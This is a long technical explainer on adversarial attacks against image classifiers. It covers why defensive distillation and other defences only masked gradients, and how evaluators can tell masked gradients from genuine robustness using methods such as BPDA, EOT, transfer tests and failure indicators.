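The confidence scores also suggested saturation. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 network was 81.39% accurate, and its average confidence, counting wrong predictions as zero, was 81.06%. Its correct predictions therefore had an average probability of about 99.6%.

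### Why each attack failed

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and measured the logits. The mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 on the ordinary MNIST network and 482 on the one distilled at T = 100. In most cases, the distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes were so small that they rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradients. The earlier attacks all failed on distilled networks, though not all for the same reason.

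L-BFGS found a zero gradient at the original picture and stopped, as it would at a minimum. The failure probably depended on the code computing the probabilities before taking their logarithm. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS worked again once they gave it the margin loss, and that dividing the logits by T also restores the gradient.

**DeepFool.** This attack estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing a margin by the length of its gradient. If the margin is computed from logits, scaling up the logits multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the estimate unchanged. Carlini and Wagner attribute the attack's failure to zero gradients in the softmax output, so they presumably ran it on probabilities. The margin between probabilities is almost 1 and its gradient is almost zero, which makes the estimate far too large. For the two-pixel classifier with logits 20 times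 larger, the estimated distance is about 2.4 million units instead of 0.2.

**The saliency-map attack on probabilities.** Papernot and colleagues used this version against their defence. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the target's probability lowers the others by the same total, and β = −α. The attack therefore looks for the pair of pixels that raises the target's probability fastest. On a saturated network, α rounds to zero for every pair, so the attack has no basis for ranking them. The code can then either stop or choose pixels arbitrarily until it reaches its limit. It probably kept going, since it changed 110 pixels on average.

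The part of this attack meant to raise the target class's probability has no usable gradient, because the attack differentiates the probability itself and not its logarithm. The part meant to lower the current class's probability has no usable gradient either, and Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, attribute the attack's failure to that part.

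**The saliency-map attack on logits** was the version originally published, and its gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure to weighting all logit changes equally. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, from −100 to −85. The least likely class still has no chance of being predicted, but β is positive if the other logits stay the same, so the attack rejects a useful pixel.

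They add that distillation makes this worse by enlarging the logits. But scale alone can't be the cause, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pair's score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If this version works on an ordinary network and fails on a distilled one, the relative sizes of the logit gradients must also have changed.

### Attacks that worked

The first repair needed only small changes to the saliency-map attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by T before the softmax, which gave the probabilities usable gradients again. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, so the search took hundreds of times less computation.

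On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, this attack reached the target label in 96.4% of cases and changed an average of 36.4 pixels. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed an average of 45 pixels. The distilled network looks weaker, but Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks.

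Their later attacks with the margin loss succeeded on every picture for both kinds of network, so they allow a better comparison. The table gives the mean distances for randomly chosen targets, with T = 100 for the distilled networks.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
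| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, distillation increased the mean L2 distance by 25%. Papernot and colleagues had reported a ninefold increase in the number of changed pixels for the easiest target, from 12 to 110. The closest match to that measure is the best-case L0 result, where the average rose by 18%, from 8.5 pixels to 10.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fits the MNIST results but understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 distance rose by 82% for random targets and doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, for the easiest targets. A distance of 0.36 is still less than the L2 size of 0.5 at which RobustBench compares models, and is far from the near-immunity inferred from the failed attacks.

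To test whether temperature affected robustness, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the success rate of the saliency-map attack fell rapidly, as in the original experiment, but the mean distance found by their L2 attack did not change (correlation −0.05). Raising the temperature therefore made the weak attack fail more often without moving the adversarial images farther away. Temperature can't explain the 25% increase in distance on MNIST, which may come from the soft labels or from chance differences between training runs. They didn't report this test for CIFAR-10, so the cause of the larger increase there is less clear.

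### The high-confidence transfer test

An attacker can also avoid using the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. To make the images more likely to transfer, they raised κ from 0 to 40, where κ is the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit on the ordinary network.

The share of images that also fooled the distilled network rose with κ and reached 100% at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough when the second network was an ordinary one. The distilled network was somewhat harder to fool this way, which fits the modest increase in distance.

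The test does not use the distilled network's gradients, so saturation can't interfere with it. A successful transfer proves that adversarial images exist for the defended model, but it does not measure the smallest perturbation, because κ is above zero. Carlini and Wagner recommend running the test on every new defence, alongside a direct attack.

### The fast gradient sign results

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) presented further evidence for the defence in July 2016, the same month the rescaled saliency-map attack appeared. It tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in one step, using only the sign of each pixel's gradient. With ε = 0.3, the attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of pictures, but its success rate was below 1.5% on a network distilled at temperature T = 100.

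This result adds little support for the defence, because a second attack that relies on the same vanishing gradient should fail too. Carlini and Wagner's own distilled network misclassified 0.9% of clean digits. If the success rate counts such errors, they may account for much of the attack's remaining success. Papernot and McDaniel do not mention the rescaled attack.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain one result. Dividing the logits by T should have repaired the fast gradient sign method, as it had repaired other attacks, but they write that distillation still withstood that attack. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's report for this, although that report does not describe dividing the logits by T.

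Ross and Doshi-Velez, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), found that distilled networks were about as vulnerable as others to a targeted version of the method, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. A follow-up, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), found that on MNIST, a distilled network's log-probability gradients for the classes it did not predict were many orders of magnitude larger than those of the other models. This fits the earlier formula, in which the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy does not vanish when the softmax saturates.

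Katzir and Elovici reproduced the difference on a two-class version of MNIST with T = 30. The untargeted method failed on most pictures and the targeted one succeeded, even though both have the same goal when there are only two classes. Carlini and Wagner define the fast gradient sign method in its targeted form, so it should have worked. But it is a weak attack, and on their ordinary MNIST network it reached only 42% of random targets, even with ε chosen separately for each picture. This weakness may have contributed to the failure, but it doesn't explain why distillation would still make a difference after the division.

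Two of Katzir and Elovici's conclusions are too strong. They call defensive distillation completely effective against untargeted attacks, but their proof covers only attacks that use the cross-entropy, and an untargeted attack can use the margin loss. They also argue that a network can resist targeted attacks only by losing its ability to learn, because training relies on the same gradients. But a defence can move the boundary further away and leave the gradients intact. Adversarial training did this, raising the mean minimum distance by a factor of 4.2 in the exact measurements described earlier.

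In their most useful experiment, they trained a single network at a high temperature, without the second network, and then set the temperature back to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it had the same accuracy and resistance to attack as with the full procedure, so the soft labels were not needed for the effect. The networks that Yang and colleagues built in 2022 reached a similar state without any temperature, by training directly for large margins.

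### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a defence removes the gradients that an attack needs without making the model itself less prone to error. Their revised method no longer uses a high temperature:

1. Train the first network normally, at temperature 1.
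2. Run it 20 times on each training picture with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and measure how much the logits vary.
3. Add an outlier class and give it more of the label's probability the more the logits varied. The correct class gets the rest.
4. Train the second network on these labels at temperature 1, with an extra loss term based on logit margins.

An attack now fails if the network either keeps the correct label or assigns the picture to the outlier class. The defended network was 97.28% accurate on clean MNIST digits, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. Against the defended network, a large share of fast gradient and saliency-map attacks with perturbations of L2 size below 4 failed.

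Papernot and McDaniel also tested for gradient masking by making adversarial images on substitute networks, both defended and undefended. These images fooled the revised network about as often as images made directly on it. If masked gradients had been the main obstacle, the transferred images should have fooled it clearly more often. This evidence is better than the original paper's, but it supports a different method, not the claim that a high temperature makes a network robust.

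The evidence for the new method is also limited. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST. Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack may have been weaker than the original, because it fooled the undefended network in 96% of cases, while the original had succeeded every time. Their version still got past the revised defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5, and an attacker can choose κ.

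## Telling a masked gradient from a robust model

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, a term from a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues on black-box attacks. A defence masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist near the original image but the gradients don't help an attack find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, such as those that compress every image before classifying it. Masking can also develop during training, even when no identifiable component in the code causes it.

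A search for adversarial perturbations can fail or return large distances whether the model is robust or its gradient is masked. Telling the two cases apart takes further tests, and the right ones depend on what is masking the gradient.

### Four causes besides saturation

**Non-differentiable steps.** Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to one of five grey levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). The picture (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.5, 1), where the margin is 0.6. If pixel 1 brightens by slightly more than 0.125, it rounds to 0.75 and the margin falls to −0.15. Rounding has cut the smallest perturbation from 0.224 to about 0.125, but it has also made the gradient zero at almost every picture. A penalty attack therefore stays at the original picture, while DDN and FMN enlarge the radius but have no direction to move in.

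The standard correction is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation. When that step returns roughly its input, as rounding does, the identity function works as the approximation. The gradient in the example is then (−3, −4) again, and a search that follows it changes the label at about (0.125, 0.1). That perturbation has size 0.16, which is 28% larger than the smallest one, because the search keeps brightening pixel 2 after rounding has already made it white. Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA often needs more iterations, because each gradient is only approximate.

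Some defences randomise the classifier by adding noise, resizing the picture at random or switching off random neurons. Each gradient then comes from a slightly different classifier, so a step that helps against one may not help against the next. The label check is random too, so a minimum-norm search may save a perturbation that fooled the classifier only once and report a distance that is too small. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. Athalye and colleagues also tried a strict label check, which counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong in all ten of ten trials.

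**Very deep or repeated computation** can mask a gradient. For example, a purifier runs an optimisation loop or a generative model to clean the picture before classification. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and a factor of 1.2 enlarges it 80 million times. No single penalty constant suits such a gradient. An attacker can avoid backpropagating through the loop by searching only among pictures that the purifier leaves unchanged, or by using BPDA.

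When the loss surface is full of local minima, the gradient exists and may have an ordinary size, but it describes the loss only very close to the image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss along the gradient's direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. On masked networks, the loss rose sharply near the image and then fell again. A solver that estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the gradient's length would put the boundary far too close and then have to change direction at every step. Evaluators usually respond by averaging the gradient over random points near the image, adding restarts or changing the loss.

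### A case where the minimum-norm attack succeeded every time

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found masking in networks not designed to resist attacks. They trained MNIST classifiers with a method that protects the training data's privacy by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding noise. With some settings, most of the gradients inside the network were zero and the rest were extremely large.

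They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 20,000 iterations on three masked networks and compared them with an ordinary network of the same architecture. They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original, checking only the label.

| Network | L2 perturbation at which Carlini-Wagner reached 100% success | Boundary Attack success within an L2 size of 1 |
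|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| Masked, first | 1.34 | 95.3% |
| Masked, second | 1.64 | 80.7% |
| Masked, third | 1.82 | 82.7% |

All three masked networks look more robust than the ordinary one when measured by Carlini-Wagner distances, but the Boundary Attack shows that they are far more fragile. The Carlini-Wagner attack never failed on any of them, so its success rate didn't reveal the masking. The same kind of training produced no comparable plateau in attack success on a second architecture, LeNet, so the privacy method alone doesn't explain the masking.

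### What remained of the ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within each paper's own perturbation limits.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
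| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | non-differentiable step | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector of adversarial pictures | non-differentiable step or unstable arithmetic | 5% |
| Compression, patching and other input transformations | non-differentiable steps and randomness | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | 0% |
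| PixelDefend, a purifier | repeated computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a purifier | repeated computation | 55% |

The original evaluations had reported accuracy under attack of 46% for PixelDefend, 32.8% for random resizing and above 60% for the best input transformations. Defense-GAN's 55% may overstate its robustness. Its generator can itself produce adversarial pictures, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged, so the defense disrupted them only because its purifier was imprecise.

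The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy and the other kept 15%, the latter against perturbations half as large. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what either paper claimed.

Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. A network with thermometer encoding, trained on pictures from its designers' own attack, had a reported accuracy of 80% under that attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what the same kind of training achieves without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. The original tests had already shown a sign of masking, since pictures made on another network lowered the accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had more information, lowered it only to 80%.

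### A test procedure

The cheap tests come first, since a failure there makes the later results meaningless.

1. *Check the gradients and the loss.* For about ten pictures, print the loss, the gradient's length and the share of its entries that are exactly zero. Run the same picture twice to find out whether the model is random. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients on two networks that classify marks on voting ballots. Their outputs were often exactly 1 and 0, and the cause was floating-point rounding. A modified version of the DLR loss solved the problem.

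2. *Remove the size limit.* An attack that may change every pixel freely should succeed on every picture, because it could turn them all into the same grey. A minimum-norm attack provides this test at no extra cost. Success should also never fall as the limit grows, since the larger set of pictures contains the smaller one. On one ballot network, the success of APGD did not rise steadily with the limit.

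3. *Compare one step with many.* If a single gradient step fools more pictures than an iterative attack, the iterative attack is stuck. A huge gap the other way is also suspicious. Gomes trained a network on one-step adversarial pictures of size 16/255. It classified 71% of clean pictures correctly, 77% after a one-step attack of size 8/255, and none after an iterative attack of the same size. On a network trained with iterative attacks of size 8/255, the two figures were 35% and 29.5%.

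4. *Compare with an attack that uses no gradients.* It has less information, so it shouldn't win. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks. If the gradient-free attack doesn't win, that proves little. On a defence called Adversarial Interpolation, Gomes measured 73.5% robust accuracy with PGD and 73% with a gradient-free attack, but AutoAttack brought it down to 39%.

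5. *Increase the number of iterations.* Robust accuracy should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the last iteration, the run was too short. If it levels off early and an unlimited attack still fails, more iterations probably won't help.

6. *Plot the loss surface.* Choose one direction that leads to an adversarial picture, if any attack has found one, and a random direction at right angles to it. Evaluate the loss on a grid of small steps along both. Dense spikes mean that single gradients are poor guides. A smooth plot is weaker evidence, because it covers two dimensions out of thousands.

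7. *Change the loss.* Run both cross-entropy and a logit loss, because neither is safe alone.

8. *Try transfer.* Run the high-confidence transfer test that Carlini and Wagner used on distilled networks. If the transferred pictures beat the direct attack, the direct attack is failing.

9. *Adapt the attack to the defence.* List every component between the picture and the label, including detectors and random steps, and make sure that the attack takes each one into account. Then repeat the earlier tests, because the adapted attack can fail too.

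Steps 4 and 8 need care because a defence can mislead attacks that rely on the model's scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that deliberately shifts the direction an attacker infers from those scores. Averaging over more queries removes noise but not a constant shift, so the gradient-free test should include an attack that uses only the predicted labels, such as the Boundary Attack.

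If adversarial examples made on another network fail to transfer to a model, that doesn't show the model's gradients are unmasked, since the two networks may just be too different. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients are not obfuscated, partly because direct attacks had strong effects and transferred ones had none. That is reasonable evidence that the gradients carry some information, but the paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

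| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient is zero or "not a number" | saturated softmax or non-differentiable step | attack the logits; use BPDA |
| Same picture gives different losses | randomness | use EOT; repeat the label check |
| Loss jumps between almost identical pictures | jagged loss surface | average gradients over nearby points |
| Gradient is astronomically large or small | repeated computation | search among the purifier's fixed points; use BPDA |
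| Unlimited attack fails | flat region or unsuitable loss | change the loss; add restarts |
| One step beats many | iterative attack is stuck | change the step size; add restarts |
| Gradient-free or transferred pictures do better | masked gradient | examine each component; adapt the attack |
| Success still rising at the last iteration | run too short | add iterations or enlarge the steps |
| Attack beats a simplified copy of the model only | attack leaves out part of the defence | put that part back, with BPDA if necessary |

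### Indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues turn several of these checks into numbers that software can compute for each picture. They define six indicators:

- *Unavailable gradients:* the gradient has zero length or its computation returns an error.
- *Unstable predictions:* across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average.
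- *Silent success:* the attack found an adversarial picture along the way but returned a later one that is not adversarial.
- *Incomplete optimisation:* the best loss improved in the last ten steps by at least 1% of its range over the whole run.
- *Transfer failure:* the picture fools the simplified model that the attack used but not the real one.
- *Unconstrained failure:* an attack without a size limit fails.

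An evaluator computes the first two on about ten pictures and fixes any problems before the main run. The next three come from the main run. If none of them explains why the attack fails, the evaluator tries the unlimited attack on a few pictures.

Silent success was an error in the attack code. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. A wrapper like AttackBench's corrects it.

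The indicators were tested on seven defences, with 100 images for each. Six of the defences were already known to have misleading evaluations. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, under APGD with two losses, and after repairs based on the indicators.

| Defence | Main warning | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
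| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable predictions | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | incomplete optimisation | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | incomplete optimisation | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

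On four of the defences, the better of the two APGD runs came within two percentage points of the repaired attack, so trying both losses would have been enough. It would not have been enough for the two defences with unstable losses or for JPEG compression. Cross-entropy failed completely on the distilled network, while DLR left 68% robust accuracy on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which includes a detector that rejects suspicious images.

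The JPEG result shows why an attack has to include the whole defence. The original evaluation ran DeepFool on the network without compression, then tested the resulting images on the network with compression. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so compression could easily move the images back across it. The repaired attack used BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression step and optimised for high confidence in the wrong label.

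Pintor and colleagues attacked MNIST models with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.5, a size at which no classifier can be much more than 10% accurate. Measuring a much higher accuracy proves that the attack failed. Low accuracy is expected at this size even from a robust model, so it can't be used to judge robustness.

Two models with sound evaluations, one undefended and one adversarially trained, set off no indicators. But six other published robust models all set off the unconstrained-failure indicator, and the paper calls their evaluations unreliable. That goes further than the evidence, which came from ten pictures per model. On one of the six, a model that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled pictures, unlimited APGD failed on three or four of the ten. Gomes ran unlimited PGD on a model from the same defence and fooled it on every picture. The indicator is a reason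 to change the attack, but it doesn't by itself show that a model's robust accuracy is wrong.

A better attack may still succeed even if no indicator appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of error but can't prove that no errors remain.

### A model that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

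- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Unlimited attacks don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial pictures that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger size limit doesn't increase success.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" said that its list of five signs of masked gradients might not cover every case, but later papers treated the absence of all five as evidence that a defence was sound.

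*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the strength of the noise through adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ImageNet models with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They then repeated the attack on the noisy models with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for the ResNet-50 and five for the transformer.

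| Model and L-infinity size | No noise | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S transformer, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S transformer, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

These rows cover one way of sharing the noise settings across a layer. In all 16 combinations the team tried, the noise raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD and lowered it under PGD with EOT. The remaining accuracy comes from adversarial training, which the models without noise also had.

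The checklist can miss such a model because it checks how attacks rank against each other. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way on average, so many steps beat one step, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and attacks succeed more often when larger perturbations are allowed. The noise weakens the gradient attacks without reversing any of these comparisons. So although a warning sign is good evidence of masking, finding none is only weak evidence that the gradients are not masked.

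The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes all five tests, and do not report running all five on their own ImageNet models. This hardly affects the practical lesson that testing whether a random defence is robust requires an attack that averages over the randomness. They caution that even such an attack won't expose every masked model.

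### Masking as a matter of degree

The checks so far give yes-or-no answers, but Gomes tried to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients. He recommended two of the measures he tested. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single gradient step and from ten steps of PGD. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other is the average similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps, which is low when the attack keeps changing direction.

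| CIFAR-10 network | One-step to PGD similarity at 8/255 | Accuracy, one-step | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD pictures | 0.72 | 35% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 76% | 39% |
| Trained on one-step pictures of size 16/255 | 0.07 | 77% | 0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 43% | 0% |

Among the defended networks, lower similarity goes with a larger gap between one-step accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, so the measure ranks them sensibly. But an undefended network scores as low as the most heavily masked one, even though iterative attacks fool it easily. The measure therefore describes how irregular the loss surface is, and a low score is a warning only when someone also claims that the network is robust.

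The test of the measure is also partly circular, because Gomes decided which networks were masked by comparing the accuracy gaps between single-step attacks and PGD, and a single step that points away from the PGD perturbation will usually do worse than PGD. The similarity can't reveal a network on which both attacks go wrong in the same way, and it is undefined when the gradient is zero. Scores also vary with the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust reference model. Gomes's report is a draft with working notes still in the text, and its figures come from one data set. Its measures are useful for deciding which models to examine first.

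### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that seemed to reach leading robustness without adversarial training. It works in three stages:

1. Make copies of the picture at several resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and feed them all to the network together.
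2. Predict the label separately from several of the network's internal layers, on the grounds that a perturbation which fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.
3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. For each class, it then takes a middling score, such as the third highest across the layers, in place of the average.

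Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They also showed that optimising an image for a class produced recognisable features of that class. This suggested that the gradients were informative, because many robust models behave the same way.

The design contained two warning signs, randomness and CrossMax. With CrossMax, the output for each class follows the score of one layer, and which layer that is changes as the attack proceeds. The designers wanted this because the attacker's target keeps changing, but it also means each gradient carries information about only a few of the layers that the attack has to fool.

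In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used existing tests to find two more signs of masked gradients. A plot of the loss surface was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed and somewhat smoother when they averaged over them. They also ran the test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation code passed this test only 60% of the time.

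Their attack adds standard corrections one at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, tested on the real model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with the margin loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
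| Best of this attack and a similar one built on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images, with standard deviations of about one to four points. Plain PGD with many steps already lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, so a longer run of an ordinary attack would have raised doubts about the model's robustness. Replacing CrossMax during the attack lowered accuracy by a further 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 points on CIFAR-100.

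These numbers are corrected. The first version, in November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack broke the size limit because it ran in up to 20 rounds and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error and measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, with a possible maximum of 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. For the new version, they saved the adversarial pictures to disk and used a separate script to check them against the original data and the original defence. Any evaluator can run this check, which would have caught the error.

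Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and found a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues had used the released training code because the larger models behind the best published results were not available, so their 13.6% comes from a different model than Fort's. If his figure is in the low twenties, his own attack also removed more than half of the robustness first claimed.

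His other objection is that if a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new label is hardly a mistake. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, a house that the model now labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Asked to choose from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. Two selected pictures and a restricted list of answers aren't enough to establish how often perturbations change what people see. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations in their own adversarial pictures were interpretable and others did not seem to be.

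### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes two recent forms of gradient masking. Some purifiers based on diffusion models, which clean an image by adding noise and then removing it, come with code that computes the wrong gradient. TRADES, a common method of adversarial training, can produce masked models under certain settings. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single testing procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

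The same error occurs in privacy research. Model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training pictures from a trained model, also rely on optimisation. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), designers of defences changed the gradients these attacks follow but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the privacy they reported was due to inadequate testing.

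Some defences keep most of their robust accuracy under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress each picture and rebuild it before classification. One, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, lost its robust accuracy once the attacks were adapted to it. Those that rebuilt pictures with high realism lost only a little. On a high-realism version of a model called CRDR, the attack that used the true gradient was the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if the gradient were not masked.

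At the largest perturbation size, 16/255, however, an attack that took its gradient from a substitute network sometimes beat the one that used the true gradient, which suggests that masking had increased. A minimum-norm search reaches perturbations this large on the images whose classification is hardest to change. Its robustness-perturbation curve could therefore be accurate at small sizes and too high at large ones, so the diagnostic tests need repeating at several sizes along the curve.
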